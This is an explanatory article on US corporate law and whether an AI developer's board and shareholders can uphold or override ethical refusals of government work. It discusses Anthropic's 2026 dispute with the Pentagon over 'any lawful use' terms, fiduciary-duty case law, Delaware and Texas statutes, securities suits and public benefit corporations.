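# Can a public company's board hold an AI lab to its ethical choices? Refusing government contracts, and the governance structures tried

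## Who decides whether a company sells to a government

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers of large AI models sell access to those models to businesses, the public and governments, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. A developer may think it wrong to provide some of what government customers want, such as help choosing targets or sifting data about a country's own residents, even where the law permits it. Company law and the voting rights agreed between founders and investors largely determine whether the developer can refuse the work and who inside the company decides.

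In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered that AI contracts with his department (called the Department of War in official papers since 2025) allow any lawful use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused in February to drop its own limits on how they could be used. In November it became a public company, listed on the Nasdaq.

### From shareholders to a signature

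A corporation's shareholders elect its board of directors. The board picks the chief executive and oversees the senior managers, who hire everyone else, run the business and sign its contracts, including those with governments.

In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives the job of running a company to its board, or to people working under the board's direction, rather than to shareholders. Every other state has an equivalent, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. At a large company, executives working under the board's direction sign most contracts without asking the directors, who meet a handful of times a year. A sale to a defense ministry typically reaches the board only if executives bring it there or the directors have reserved such decisions for themselves.

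Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it, shareholders elect a company's directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the company's founding document provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. If 13 months pass without a meeting, any shareholder can ask a court to order one. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors, with or without a reason, though many companies limit this power by electing only a third of the board each year. Shareholders can normally remove directors on such a board before their terms end only for wrongdoing, so hostile shareholders need two annual meetings to win a majority of the seats.

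Shareholders can also put a shareholder proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, but the result is usually advisory. None of these powers lets them order an executive to sign or cancel a contract. Shareholders who wanted a Pentagon deal that management had refused would have to elect new directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive.

Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and customers, employees and the public have no comparable powers. Anthropic pointed this out when it announced its own unusual governance arrangements, and added that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. It concluded that every main mechanism of accountability pushes a board towards the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic was arguing for an alternative, but this is the standard account of how boards are held accountable.

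### Duties, charters and lawsuits

Directors owe the company and its shareholders *fiduciary duties*, the legal obligations of people who manage property for others. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's guide to its company law, describes a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and courts generally find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, courts leave directors' business decisions alone if the directors are informed, honest and free of conflicts.

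The duty of loyalty also forbids directors to break the law for profit. This helps little with government work, because most disputes there are over uses the customer considers lawful. The guide's standard for ethics is much looser. Directors should consider which legal and ethical course serves stockholders best. This treats ethics as a means to the shareholders' benefit, and the board must judge how much weight to give it.

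A company's *charter*, or certificate of incorporation, is its founding document and can change many of the defaults described so far. It states the company's purpose and divides the stock into *share classes*, groups of shares with different rights. One class may carry more votes than another, or none. A class may also have the right to elect particular directors, and then only its holders can remove those directors without cause.

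Anthropic uses this freedom heavily in its charter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy one. Each of those Class A shares has one vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners, have the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one.

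A *controlling shareholder* has enough votes to decide most shareholder questions alone. The obvious case is a person with more than half the votes. Under the Delaware Code, a person also qualifies by having the right to choose a majority of the board, or by having at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority, if the combination amounts to the same power as a majority. A founder who runs the company with 35% of the votes could therefore count. In such a company, what the shareholders will tolerate depends mostly on what one person or a small group wants.

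Shareholders who cannot win a vote may still sue. If a director harms the company, the right to sue belongs to the company, and the board decides whether to use it. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* explains that directors may be reluctant to sue a colleague, and more so when all of them are accused. The law therefore lets a shareholder bring a *derivative suit* on the company's behalf, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) explains that the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, unless a majority of directors have such an interest in the matter that asking would be futile.

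A shareholder needs only one share to bring a derivative suit, but Open Casebook's *DGCL § 327* stresses that they must have held it at the time of the alleged wrong. The rule stops people from buying shares in order to sue over past conduct. It would also seem to bar investors who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 from bringing a derivative suit over the refusal in February.

All this is Delaware law because the state where a company incorporates governs the relations between its directors and shareholders, wherever its headquarters are, according to the State of Delaware's *About Delaware's General Corporation Law*. Anthropic has its offices in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation, as are most other American AI developers. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

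Companies choose Delaware for its flexible statute and for the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court with a long record of decisions. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* reports that the state is home to over two thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of US stock market debuts in 2025. *DExit* (2026) reports lower figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, with Delaware's share of debuts just under 62% in 2025, against more than 80% in the three years before, and Nevada's at nearly 17%. The two counts may cover different sets of companies, and Delaware has a reason to prefer the higher one.

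Facing that competition, Delaware's legislature changed the statute in March 2025. The new law shields deals with insiders if independent directors or shareholders have approved them, and it narrows companies' obligation to hand over internal records. The state's supreme court unanimously upheld it, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026). It is now somewhat harder for shareholders to get the evidence they need to challenge a board.

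### What a stock market listing changes

A private company has fairly few owners: founders, employees, investment funds and perhaps some large business partners. The big owners negotiated their terms before investing, and they cannot easily sell. After the company lists on a stock exchange, anyone can own shares. Most of the new owners will never speak to a director, and an unhappy one can sell in seconds, so management learns of their displeasure more often through the share price than through conversation.

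The company also has to explain itself in public. Its prospectus must list the risks that could hurt investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that Anthropic's list included the Pentagon and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Companies must also publish financial reports every quarter, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, wants to let them report twice a year instead. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported that professional bodies for investment advisers and analysts objected that this would widen gaps in information. The change was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) opposed it. For now, the revenue a company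 loses by turning down a large government contract can show up in its reports within about three months.

A low share price does more harm to a company that needs to raise money from investors. A profitable company can tolerate one for a while, but a company that spends more than it earns may have to sell more shares, and a low price makes that expensive. It also makes shares less attractive as pay for staff whom rivals are trying to hire. Anthropic is among the companies that spend more than they earn. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to spend its first listed years asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* foresaw "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if competitors pulled ahead. Both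 are forecasts, and there are not yet enough quarterly results to check them.

Going public also makes lawsuits more likely. Derivative suits are possible at private companies, but a listing increases the number of people who could bring one. It also exposes the company to large class actions under federal law, in which buyers of shares claim that the company misled them. Such a suit would challenge what the company told investors about a refused contract, not the refusal itself, which is one reason a prospectus lists so many risks.

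Going public does not by itself change who may sign a contract or what duties directors owe. It also need not transfer control, because a company can sell most of its economic value to the public while others keep most of the votes, if its charter provides for this beforehand.

### What the government buys, and on what terms

Under a defense contract with an AI developer, the government mainly pays for access to a model, often with engineering help to adapt it to particular tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build prototypes, under which the government could spend up to $200 million but did not promise to spend that much. Claude also reached classified networks separately, as part of the Maven Smart System, a product of the contractor Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes both arrangements. The second matters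 for any developer that sets ethical limits on how its model is used, because when a model is part of another company's product, some of the rules on its use may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies, to which the government is not a party.

The July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of deal that falls outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. Those rules give the government unusual powers, such as ending a contract at its convenience, but they also give the contractor a set procedure for resolving disputes. In an other transaction agreement, each side has few protections beyond those it negotiated.

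A developer writes its ethical choices into such a contract mainly as *usage limits*, terms that forbid certain uses of its model. The two that have caused the most trouble are bans on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of people inside the United States. According to Anthropic, neither use had ever been part of its Pentagon contracts.

An "any lawful use" term removes such limits. In the January memo, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that second instruction as covering the model's own refusals and filters, as well as contract language. The General Services Administration, which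 buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a similar clause for their contracts.

Hegseth argues that usage limits let a supplier overrule the government. Straight Arrow News reported that he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Another worry is that a supplier might switch a system off in the middle of an operation. The argument for limits is that the law does not cover everything the technology can do. Long before the dispute, Anthropic had argued that AI was advancing faster than the laws and norms that restrain other dangerous industries. If so, requiring only that a use be lawful is a weak standard in the areas where a developer would want a strong one. Tillipman accepts neither side's solution. She thinks Congress and the courts should settle such questions, because a contract binds only the parties who signed it and the public has no say in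 its terms.

The effect of a limit also depends heavily on who interprets it. Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI, which reached a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, it added a ban on "intentionally" using its system to spy on Americans at home. Tillipman doubts that this achieves much, because the government decides in the moment what the law allows, the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance as a by-product of another task, and any remedy comes months or years later. She trusts technical controls more. OpenAI says that the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, and that OpenAI controls access, can update its filters and has security-cleared staff involved. Neither the memo nor the terms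 OpenAI has disclosed specify what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use.

A company that sets usage limits therefore has to choose them before signing, respond when the customer asks to loosen them, and judge afterwards whether a particular use broke them. Executives usually make all of these decisions, often in a hurry. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that it was "rushed".

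### Being made to sell, and being stopped from selling

The question of whether a board can hold an AI developer to its ethical choices has two parts. The first is whether the board, or the shareholders behind it, can force executives to accept a contract they want to refuse because they think the work is wrong. The tools are the ones described above: instructions from the board, the dismissal of a chief executive, the election of new directors, a lawsuit, and the slower pressure of a falling share price.

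If executives want a government contract, the board has formal powers it can use to stop them. It can demand to approve such deals in advance and can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. But directors have to learn of the deal in time, and they depend on executives for most of what they know. The dismissal also has to last. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) observed that he is still there and that the directors who cared about safety have gone.

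An arrangement that protects a company from being forced to sell to a government may also make it harder to stop the company from selling. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse any contract that outside shareholders want, but can also accept one that the directors find abhorrent and replace them if they object. Strong shareholder rights can have the opposite problem, because investors can use them to punish a refusal as well as a reckless deal. Each company's case therefore bears on both forced sales and restraint, but the evidence is lopsided because refusals tend to become public, while a board that quietly talks its executives out of a contract may leave no trace.

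## What the courts let a board refuse

A shareholder who thinks a board was wrong to turn down a contract can sue but will almost certainly lose. None of the leading cases is about a company that refused to work for a government, so lawyers have to infer the answer from disputes over car prices, classified ads, a Florida schools bill and social media. Delaware's Court of Chancery heard most of these cases.

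Courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favor. Chandler (2010) explained in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* that a court will not replace the board's judgment with its own if it can attribute the decision to "any rational business purpose". A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, that they were not fully informed, or that they acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is much harder than relying on the presumption.

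The duty directors owe is stricter than the test courts usually apply to them. Laster (2024), in *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg*, calls the duty the standard of conduct and the test the standard of review. Directors should promote the value of the company for its shareholders, but under the business judgment rule a judge does not ask how well they did it. Because of this difference, a board's refusal of a contract on ethical grounds can survive in court.

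### Ford's dividends and craigslist's free ads

In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. The company had just made about $60 million in a year and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Since 1911 it had paid $41 million in special dividends. Ford stopped them, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and planned to double the factory and build a smelter. The Dodges sued, and in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court estimated that the price cut alone gave up at least $48 million.

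Ford's testimony hurt his case because it gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. They replied that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors can choose how to pursue that end, but they cannot replace it with another. The judges would have accepted a hospital for the workers as an incidental expense, but not a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' cost.

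Yet the court refused to block the expansion. "The judges are not business experts," it said, and a plan that lowers profits now may raise them later. But it upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. Ford therefore had to pay out some of the spare cash, but he could go ahead with his business decisions to build the factory and keep prices low.

Henry Ford probably could have defended the dividend policy better against the Dodges by giving ordinary commercial reasons for keeping the cash and not mentioning his philanthropy. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for the River Rouge factory, which was then under construction.

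Craigslist's directors made a similar mistake ninety years later. The classified-ads site charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its three shareholders were its founder Craig Newmark, its chief executive James Buckmaster, and eBay, which had bought 28.4% in 2004. When eBay launched a competing site in 2007, as its contract allowed, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board against eBay. Among other things, they adopted a *rights plan*, or poison pill, which kept eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake hard to sell as a block.

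The two men said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture. They feared that after their deaths their heirs might sell to eBay, which would start charging for everything. Chandler did not believe them. He found that they had acted to punish eBay for competing, and he cancelled the plan. He also rejected the defense itself, ruling that they could not adopt a poison pill to defend a policy that "admittedly seeks not to maximize" the company's economic value, because they had formed a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from an outside investor.

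The ruling is less of a threat than it sounds to a company that wants to turn down money on principle, because the case was about the poison pill. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for any ad. Courts review poison pills more strictly than ordinary decisions because directors can use them to entrench themselves, so the directors have to show that the pill was a reasonable response to a real threat. A decision to decline a contract would normally be reviewed under the more lenient business judgment rule. Under that rule, Chandler wrote, he would not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular corporate culture eventually benefits shareholders.

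An earlier episode at craigslist may better show what happens when a shareholder simply wants more profit. From 2002 Phillip Knowlton, the third shareholder before eBay, pressed the other two to charge for more of the site. They resisted, and he could not force the change, though he had a board seat and more than a quarter of the stock. He threatened to sell his shares to a competitor, and in 2004 he sold them to eBay for $16 million.

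### Is shareholder value a legal duty?

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether law or only custom requires directors to run a company for its shareholders' benefit, a principle called *shareholder primacy*. Many commentators thought Chandler's decision established that the law requires it, according to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017).

Laster agrees that it is law, at least in Delaware, and relies heavily on *Revlon*, a 1986 takeover case. Revlon's directors had decided to sell the company and favored one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of Revlon's notes. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached their duty of loyalty by putting the noteholders ahead of the shareholders. The court allowed boards to consider other groups only if shareholders get some "rationally related" benefit, and not at all once an auction is under way.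 Leo Strine, then the state's chief justice, argued in 2015 that directors must treat shareholders' welfare as their only end, and that stronger regulation would protect workers and the environment better than corporate law could.

The legal scholar Lynn Stout, the best-known critic, argued that the famous sentence in the Ford case was an aside and that the dispute was about a majority owner squeezing minority shareholders. She also pointed out that courts hardly ever enforce a duty to maximize profit outside the sale of a company. The US Supreme Court gave this side some support in *Hobby Lobby* (2014), where it wrote that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. If Stout was right, directors pay attention to the share price mainly because of how companies pay them, who elects them and what business schools teach.

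The craigslist case weakens the argument that shareholder primacy is only custom, because the court struck down a board's action and gave disregard for shareholder value as one reason. But Stout was right that courts rarely enforce it. In Delaware, shareholder primacy is best described as a real legal duty that directors can satisfy with any sincere and plausible business reason. For an AI developer, the explanation for a refusal therefore matters nearly as much as the refusal itself. A board is well protected if it says its limits help it recruit researchers and keep customers' trust. A board that makes the same decision but says it would refuse whatever the cost to shareholders gives a plaintiff strong evidence against it.

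The rule therefore gives some advantage to boards that word their reasons carefully. Some companies also have to present a moral conviction as a business strategy. Public benefit corporations partly avoid this because their directors must balance profit against other interests.

### Disney and the governor of Florida

Disney's case is the closest precedent for a lab that defies the Pentagon, because a government punished the company for publicly opposing a law. In early 2022 Florida's legislature passed a bill limiting what schools could teach about sexual orientation and gender identity. Disney at first took no public position, which angered many of its employees and the writers, actors and animators who worked with it. The board held a special meeting on March 8. The next day the chief executive, Bob Chapek, told shareholders that Disney had opposed the bill all along, and on March 28 the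 company said it wanted the law repealed or struck down.

Within weeks, on April 22, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law to dissolve the special district through which Disney had governed the land around Walt Disney World since 1967. (The state later decided to keep the district and appoint its supervisors instead.) Disney's shares fell from $145.70 on March 1 to $91.84 on July 14, a drop of 37%.

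Kenneth Simeone, a Disney shareholder since 1973, asked to inspect the company's records to investigate whether its directors had breached their duties. He needed only some evidence of possible wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. Will (2023), in *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, ruled that he had none and that he was criticizing a business decision. Speaking out risked a political backlash, while staying silent risked damage to morale and to Disney's relations with the people who make its films. Weighing those risks was up to directors without a conflict of interest.

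The judge gave no weight to the fall in Disney's share price. A drop in price alone does not suggest wrongdoing, and the only analyst's report that Simeone's lawyers cited attributed the fall to other causes, including streaming losses and an industry-wide decline. She gave considerable weight to the special meeting because it showed that the directors had discussed the issue and had not simply let management's personal views decide it. Simeone also lost because Disney had already given him the relevant minutes and policies, and because the purposes in his request were his lawyers' rather than his own. A lawyer had approached him, and a conservative legal group was advancing the costs.

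Will did not decide whether defying a clear threat could ever be grounds for suspicion. Simeone argued that the board had ignored a known danger, but Will found no evidence that anyone had threatened the special district before Disney first spoke out. The early warnings were vague, and an explicit threat came only on March 30. An AI developer would be in a somewhat different position if it refused after an official had told it exactly what the punishment would be. Its board would find it harder to say that nobody saw the loss coming, but easier to show that it knew the consequences when it decided, and the business judgment rule protects informed decisions.

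Chapek lost his job that November, though nothing in the judgment links this to the dispute.

### When the harm falls on everyone else

The shareholders in these three cases wanted more profit, but James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, wanted a court to make the company accept less. He argued that most of Meta's public investors are institutions with broad portfolios, so they do well when the whole economy does well. Directors, he said, should therefore not raise Meta's profits in ways that damage these investors' other holdings. His examples included Meta's decision to keep pursuing young users after its own research had linked Instagram to poor mental health among teenagers.

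If the plaintiff had won, an investor might have been able to sue an AI developer for taking a profitable contract that put the wider economy at risk. Laster dismissed the case. He ruled that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company, not as investors in general, employees or members of the public. He took seriously the problem of companies profiting from harm to others but thought regulation was the way to deal with it. He also cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who objected that if directors served investors' whole portfolios, competing companies might raise prices together, since an investor who owned all the companies would gain while the public lost.

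Corporate law therefore gives shareholders no general way to stop a company from doing harm that is both legal and profitable.

However, Laster also explained how a company can use its charter to restrict its own business. Most charters allow any lawful business, but founders can write a narrower purpose that forbids certain lines of work. Directors would then have to seek profit within those limits, and a shareholder could ask a court to declare anything outside them void. Laster drafted sample clauses for McRitchie's theory, and a lab could use the same method to bar itself from supplying fully autonomous weapons. Such a clause would bind later boards, whereas the business judgment rule would protect a later board that chose to accept the work. The directors and shareholders could still remove the clause by acting together to amend the charter.

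### A suit against a lab that said no

Suppose a listed Delaware lab has revenue of $40 billion a year and a market value of $600 billion. A defense agency offers it a contract worth $400 million a year, or 1% of revenue, for surveillance work that is legal but that the lab thinks is wrong. The board discusses the offer and declines. The government retaliates, as it did against Anthropic, and the lab's other customers start to worry about their own government contracts. The shares fall 20%, and shareholders lose $120 billion.

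A shareholder's lawyers would first ask for the company's records, because they need specific facts to get a lawsuit past its early stages. The Disney ruling would make this difficult, since the fall in the share price is not evidence of wrongdoing. Delaware's 2025 amendments, known as SB 21, have made it harder still. A shareholder must now describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and can normally get only formal documents such as board minutes, the materials directors received and the questionnaires about their independence. If the company keeps proper minutes, the shareholder usually cannot get emails or text messages. Simeone asked for three years of directors' emails and did not get them, even under the old law.

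The shareholder's lawyers would then have to ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile. To decide whether it would be, Delaware courts ask whether each director gained something personally from the decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or is too close to someone who gained from it or faces such liability. The shareholder can skip the request only if at least half the board is disqualified on these grounds. Voting for the refusal is not enough to disqualify a director. If the shareholder asks and the board declines to sue, the business judgment rule protects that decision too.

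Most suits of this kind would end there. If this one went on, the court would presume that the directors had acted properly and look for a rational purpose. The lab could easily supply one. It could say that its staff might leave, that its model was not reliable enough for the task, or that customers in other countries would stop trusting it with their data. The directors could easily defend giving up 1% of revenue to protect the other 99%. It would not matter how expensive the refusal turned out to be, because the court judges the decision by what the directors knew when they made it.

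The lab's charter would also protect its directors. Delaware law lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and nearly every large company does so. This protection does not cover bad faith or disloyalty. It is weaker for executives, who have been eligible for it only since 2022 and do not have it in derivative suits. A chief executive who turned the contract down without consulting anyone would therefore be more exposed to damages than the directors.

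The shareholder would probably lose early, with the directors paying nothing. No court has ruled on these exact facts, but a judge would have to depart from several settled rules for the suit to succeed.

### Facts that would change the result

A conflict of interest would do the most damage to a board's defense. If most of the directors held large stakes in a rival that picked up the contract, they would lose the presumption in their favor and would have to prove that refusing was fair to the lab. Strong opinions do not count as a conflict. Simeone's lawyers pointed out that some of Disney's directors were involved with a gay rights group that opposed the bill, and Will held that this did not make them disloyal. A director who belongs to a disarmament campaign should be safe for the same reason. Acting out of spite is riskier. Chandler ruled against Newmark and Buckmaster partly because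 he concluded that they were retaliating against eBay, so if a board's messages talked about punishing the defense secretary, they could be used against it.

The directors would also be in a weaker position if they had not considered the risks before the company refused. If the chief executive refused on a Friday evening and the board read about it on Saturday, the board would have made no decision for the business judgment rule to protect. Directors can leave most contracts to executives, but refusing one is different when it might bring government retaliation. Discussing the risks of refusing at a board meeting would probably be enough. Disney's board held a special meeting about the company's approach to the Florida bill before Disney spoke out against it. At craigslist, by contrast, Chandler found no evidence that Newmark and Buckmaster had made any informed comparison of alternatives.

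Open disregard for shareholders would be more serious than carelessness, because a court could treat it as bad faith. The charter would then no longer protect the directors, and they could owe damages personally. The evidence would probably have to be explicit, such as minutes recording that the board expected the refusal to harm shareholders in the long run and saw no benefit to them. A chief executive who says in an interview that some things matter more than money has not gone that far, although a plaintiff would certainly use the remark as evidence.

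The duty of loyalty obliges a board to refuse anything illegal. Some economists and lawyers have argued that a company may treat a fine as a price and break the law when that is profitable. Laster wrote that this argument might earn a passing grade in an economics course but "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law".

Directors must also try to find out whether the company is breaking the law. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company. Under *Caremark*, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. These claims are hard to win, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, who had no board-level system for overseeing food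 safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people.

For an AI developer with government customers, the equivalent would be a board that never asked how those customers used its models, or that ignored reports of illegal surveillance. *Caremark* gives directors a strong reason to ask, but it does not cover harmful uses that are legal. McRitchie tried to extend the doctrine to harm to the wider economy, and Laster rejected that along with the rest of his case.

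Directors who want to rule out some legal uses can adopt a policy against them. Laster noted that company officers, unlike directors, have a duty of obedience. This duty may require them to follow a board decision they disagree with, so an executive who signed a contract the policy forbids could breach a legal duty to the company. But the board would have to enforce that duty or leave it to a shareholder, who would face the difficulties just described.

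### What changed in 2025

Besides restricting access to records, SB 21 made it easier for a company to protect a deal with its controlling shareholder from challenge. For that protection, most such deals now need only the approval of a committee of independent directors, whereas the courts had also required a vote of the other shareholders. This has little to do with an ordinary refusal, but it could matter if a founder controlled both the lab and another company that stood to gain from the government's business.

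The act also shields controlling shareholders from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. In 2024 Laster had observed that Meta's charter did not protect Mark Zuckerberg, who has a majority of the votes, as a controlling shareholder.

Texas went further in May 2025 with a law, SB 29, that lets a listed company incorporated there require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they can bring a derivative suit. At the imaginary lab, a 3% stake would be worth $14.4 billion even after the fall in its shares. In Delaware one share is enough. Tesla, which had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas the year before, adopted the full 3% threshold within days.

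The Texas law also writes the business judgment rule into statute and strengthens it. A shareholder who overcomes the rule's presumption must still prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law, so gross carelessness is not enough. In Texas, even the chief executive who refused the contract alone on a Friday evening would probably face little risk of liability in a derivative suit.

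These changes protect boards whether they refuse government work or accept it. A shareholder who sued because they thought a lab had broken its ethical commitments by selling to an intelligence agency would face the same 3% threshold as one who sued because the lab had refused the sale. The large investment funds that could meet the threshold have seldom brought such suits.

### Suing over what investors were told

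None of this state law protects a listed company from federal securities class actions. Investors who bought overpriced shares sue for their own losses, so they do not need the board's permission, and the business judgment rule is no defense to a false statement. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly said something false or misleading about an important matter, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A bad decision is not in itself fraud, so lawyers look for differences between what the company said about a risk and what it knew.

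The main test of this approach in a political controversy involves the retailer Target. In May 2023 it put Pride Month merchandise at the front of its stores across the United States. Customers boycotted it, and investors say the boycott lowered its sales and share price, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Brian Craig, et al. v. Target Corporation, et al.* Craig claimed that Target had misled shareholders about its efforts to guard against social and political risks. Insurance Journal's *Target Must Face Shareholder Lawsuit Over Pride Backlash, Judge Rules* (2024) reports his claim that the board watched only for criticism from groups that wanted more diversity measures and overlooked the people who might object to them.

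Judge John Badalamenti refused to dismiss Craig's case against Target on December 4, 2024. The claims covered Target's annual reports and the proxy statements it sends to shareholders before they vote, according to A&O Shearman's *Middle District Of Florida Denies Motion To Dismiss Federal Securities Action* (2024). At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, so Craig had not proved anything, but Target had failed to end the case early. Disney's directors would probably have succeeded in doing so if Simeone had gone on to sue them.

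In February 2025 Florida's attorney general also sued Target, on behalf of the body that manages the state's pension fund. The suit was one of at least three similar cases, according to WGCU's *State lawsuit takes aim at Target on stock loss from Pride campaign* (2025). Law360's *In re Target Corp. Securities Class Action Litigation* reported that November that a consolidated group of these class actions had moved to Minnesota, where Target is based. The investors filed an amended complaint on August 6, 2026, and the litigation continues, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Target Corporation (NYSE: TGT) Securities Fraud Class Action*. There is no verdict yet on whether Target misled anyone.

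The imaginary lab should worry more about this kind of suit than about the derivative suit. If it told investors in March that its relations with the government were excellent, when its executives had already received an ultimatum, people who bought shares in April would have a plausible claim. Its best protection is to warn investors early and specifically that it may refuse government work and that the government may retaliate. A vague warning that such things could happen offers little protection if they have already started.

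Investors could also use securities law against a lab that gave in. They could sue if the lab had told them it would never allow certain uses of its model, then quietly signed a contract permitting those uses, and its shares fell when the news came out. They would need to point to a specific promise, because courts often treat general statements of principle as too vague for an investor to rely on.

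## Public benefit corporations, and how xAI gave up the status

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who turn down money on principle need to point to an eventual benefit for shareholders. Founders who dislike that rule can form a public benefit corporation (PBC) instead. A PBC can sell shares, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange like any other company, but its directors must weigh profit against other people's interests and a purpose written into the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had a similar status in Nevada but dropped it.

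Most states call the form a benefit corporation. People often confuse it with a "B Corp", which is a company of any legal form that the nonprofit B Lab has certified as meeting social and environmental standards. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records, most of them in Colorado and New York. The center found no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which it expects is one of the states with the most benefit corporations.

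### What the Delaware statute requires

Delaware created the PBC in August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. The rules are in eight short sections (361 to 368) of the state's company law. Under section 361 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the rest of that law applies to a PBC unless these sections change it. Section 368 leaves the rules for other companies unchanged.

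Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It defines public benefit broadly, as any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Its examples range from religious to technological effects. An AI developer could name the safe development of AI, and probably also a stronger national defense.

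The board's main duty, set out in section 365, is to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank or weight them. The people a surveillance system would watch surely count as materially affected, but so might the people it would protect from an attack.

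A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to the business judgment rule, but the legislature wrote it into the statute and applied it to the balancing. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

Even a director who fails the test is unlikely to owe damages. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest. The standard charter protection against damages would then cover the directors, so a shareholder who proved that the board had balanced badly could usually win, at most, a court order against the decision.

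Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. It must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board picks both the objectives and the standards, so an AI developer could report how many government contracts it had declined and why, or it could report on energy use and school programs and leave out government work. The company does not have to publish the report or hire anyone to check it, unless its charter or bylaws require that.

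Section 367, which covers lawsuits, matters more than the other remaining provisions, which are minor. Section 364 requires share certificates to mention the PBC status, and section 363 bars certain mergers with nonprofits.

### The same contract, refused and accepted

Suppose the imaginary lab from the discussion of lawsuits is a PBC whose charter commits it to developing AI for the public's benefit, and it gets the same offer of lawful surveillance work. The directors meet, read advice on the likely uses and the risk of retaliation, and vote no. They record in the minutes that shareholders will lose money, perhaps permanently, and that they think the harm to the people under surveillance matters more.

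Those minutes could help a plaintiff prove bad faith at an ordinary company, because the directors saw no benefit to shareholders. At a PBC, they are evidence that the board did its job, because the directors informed themselves, had no stake in a competitor, and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could share.

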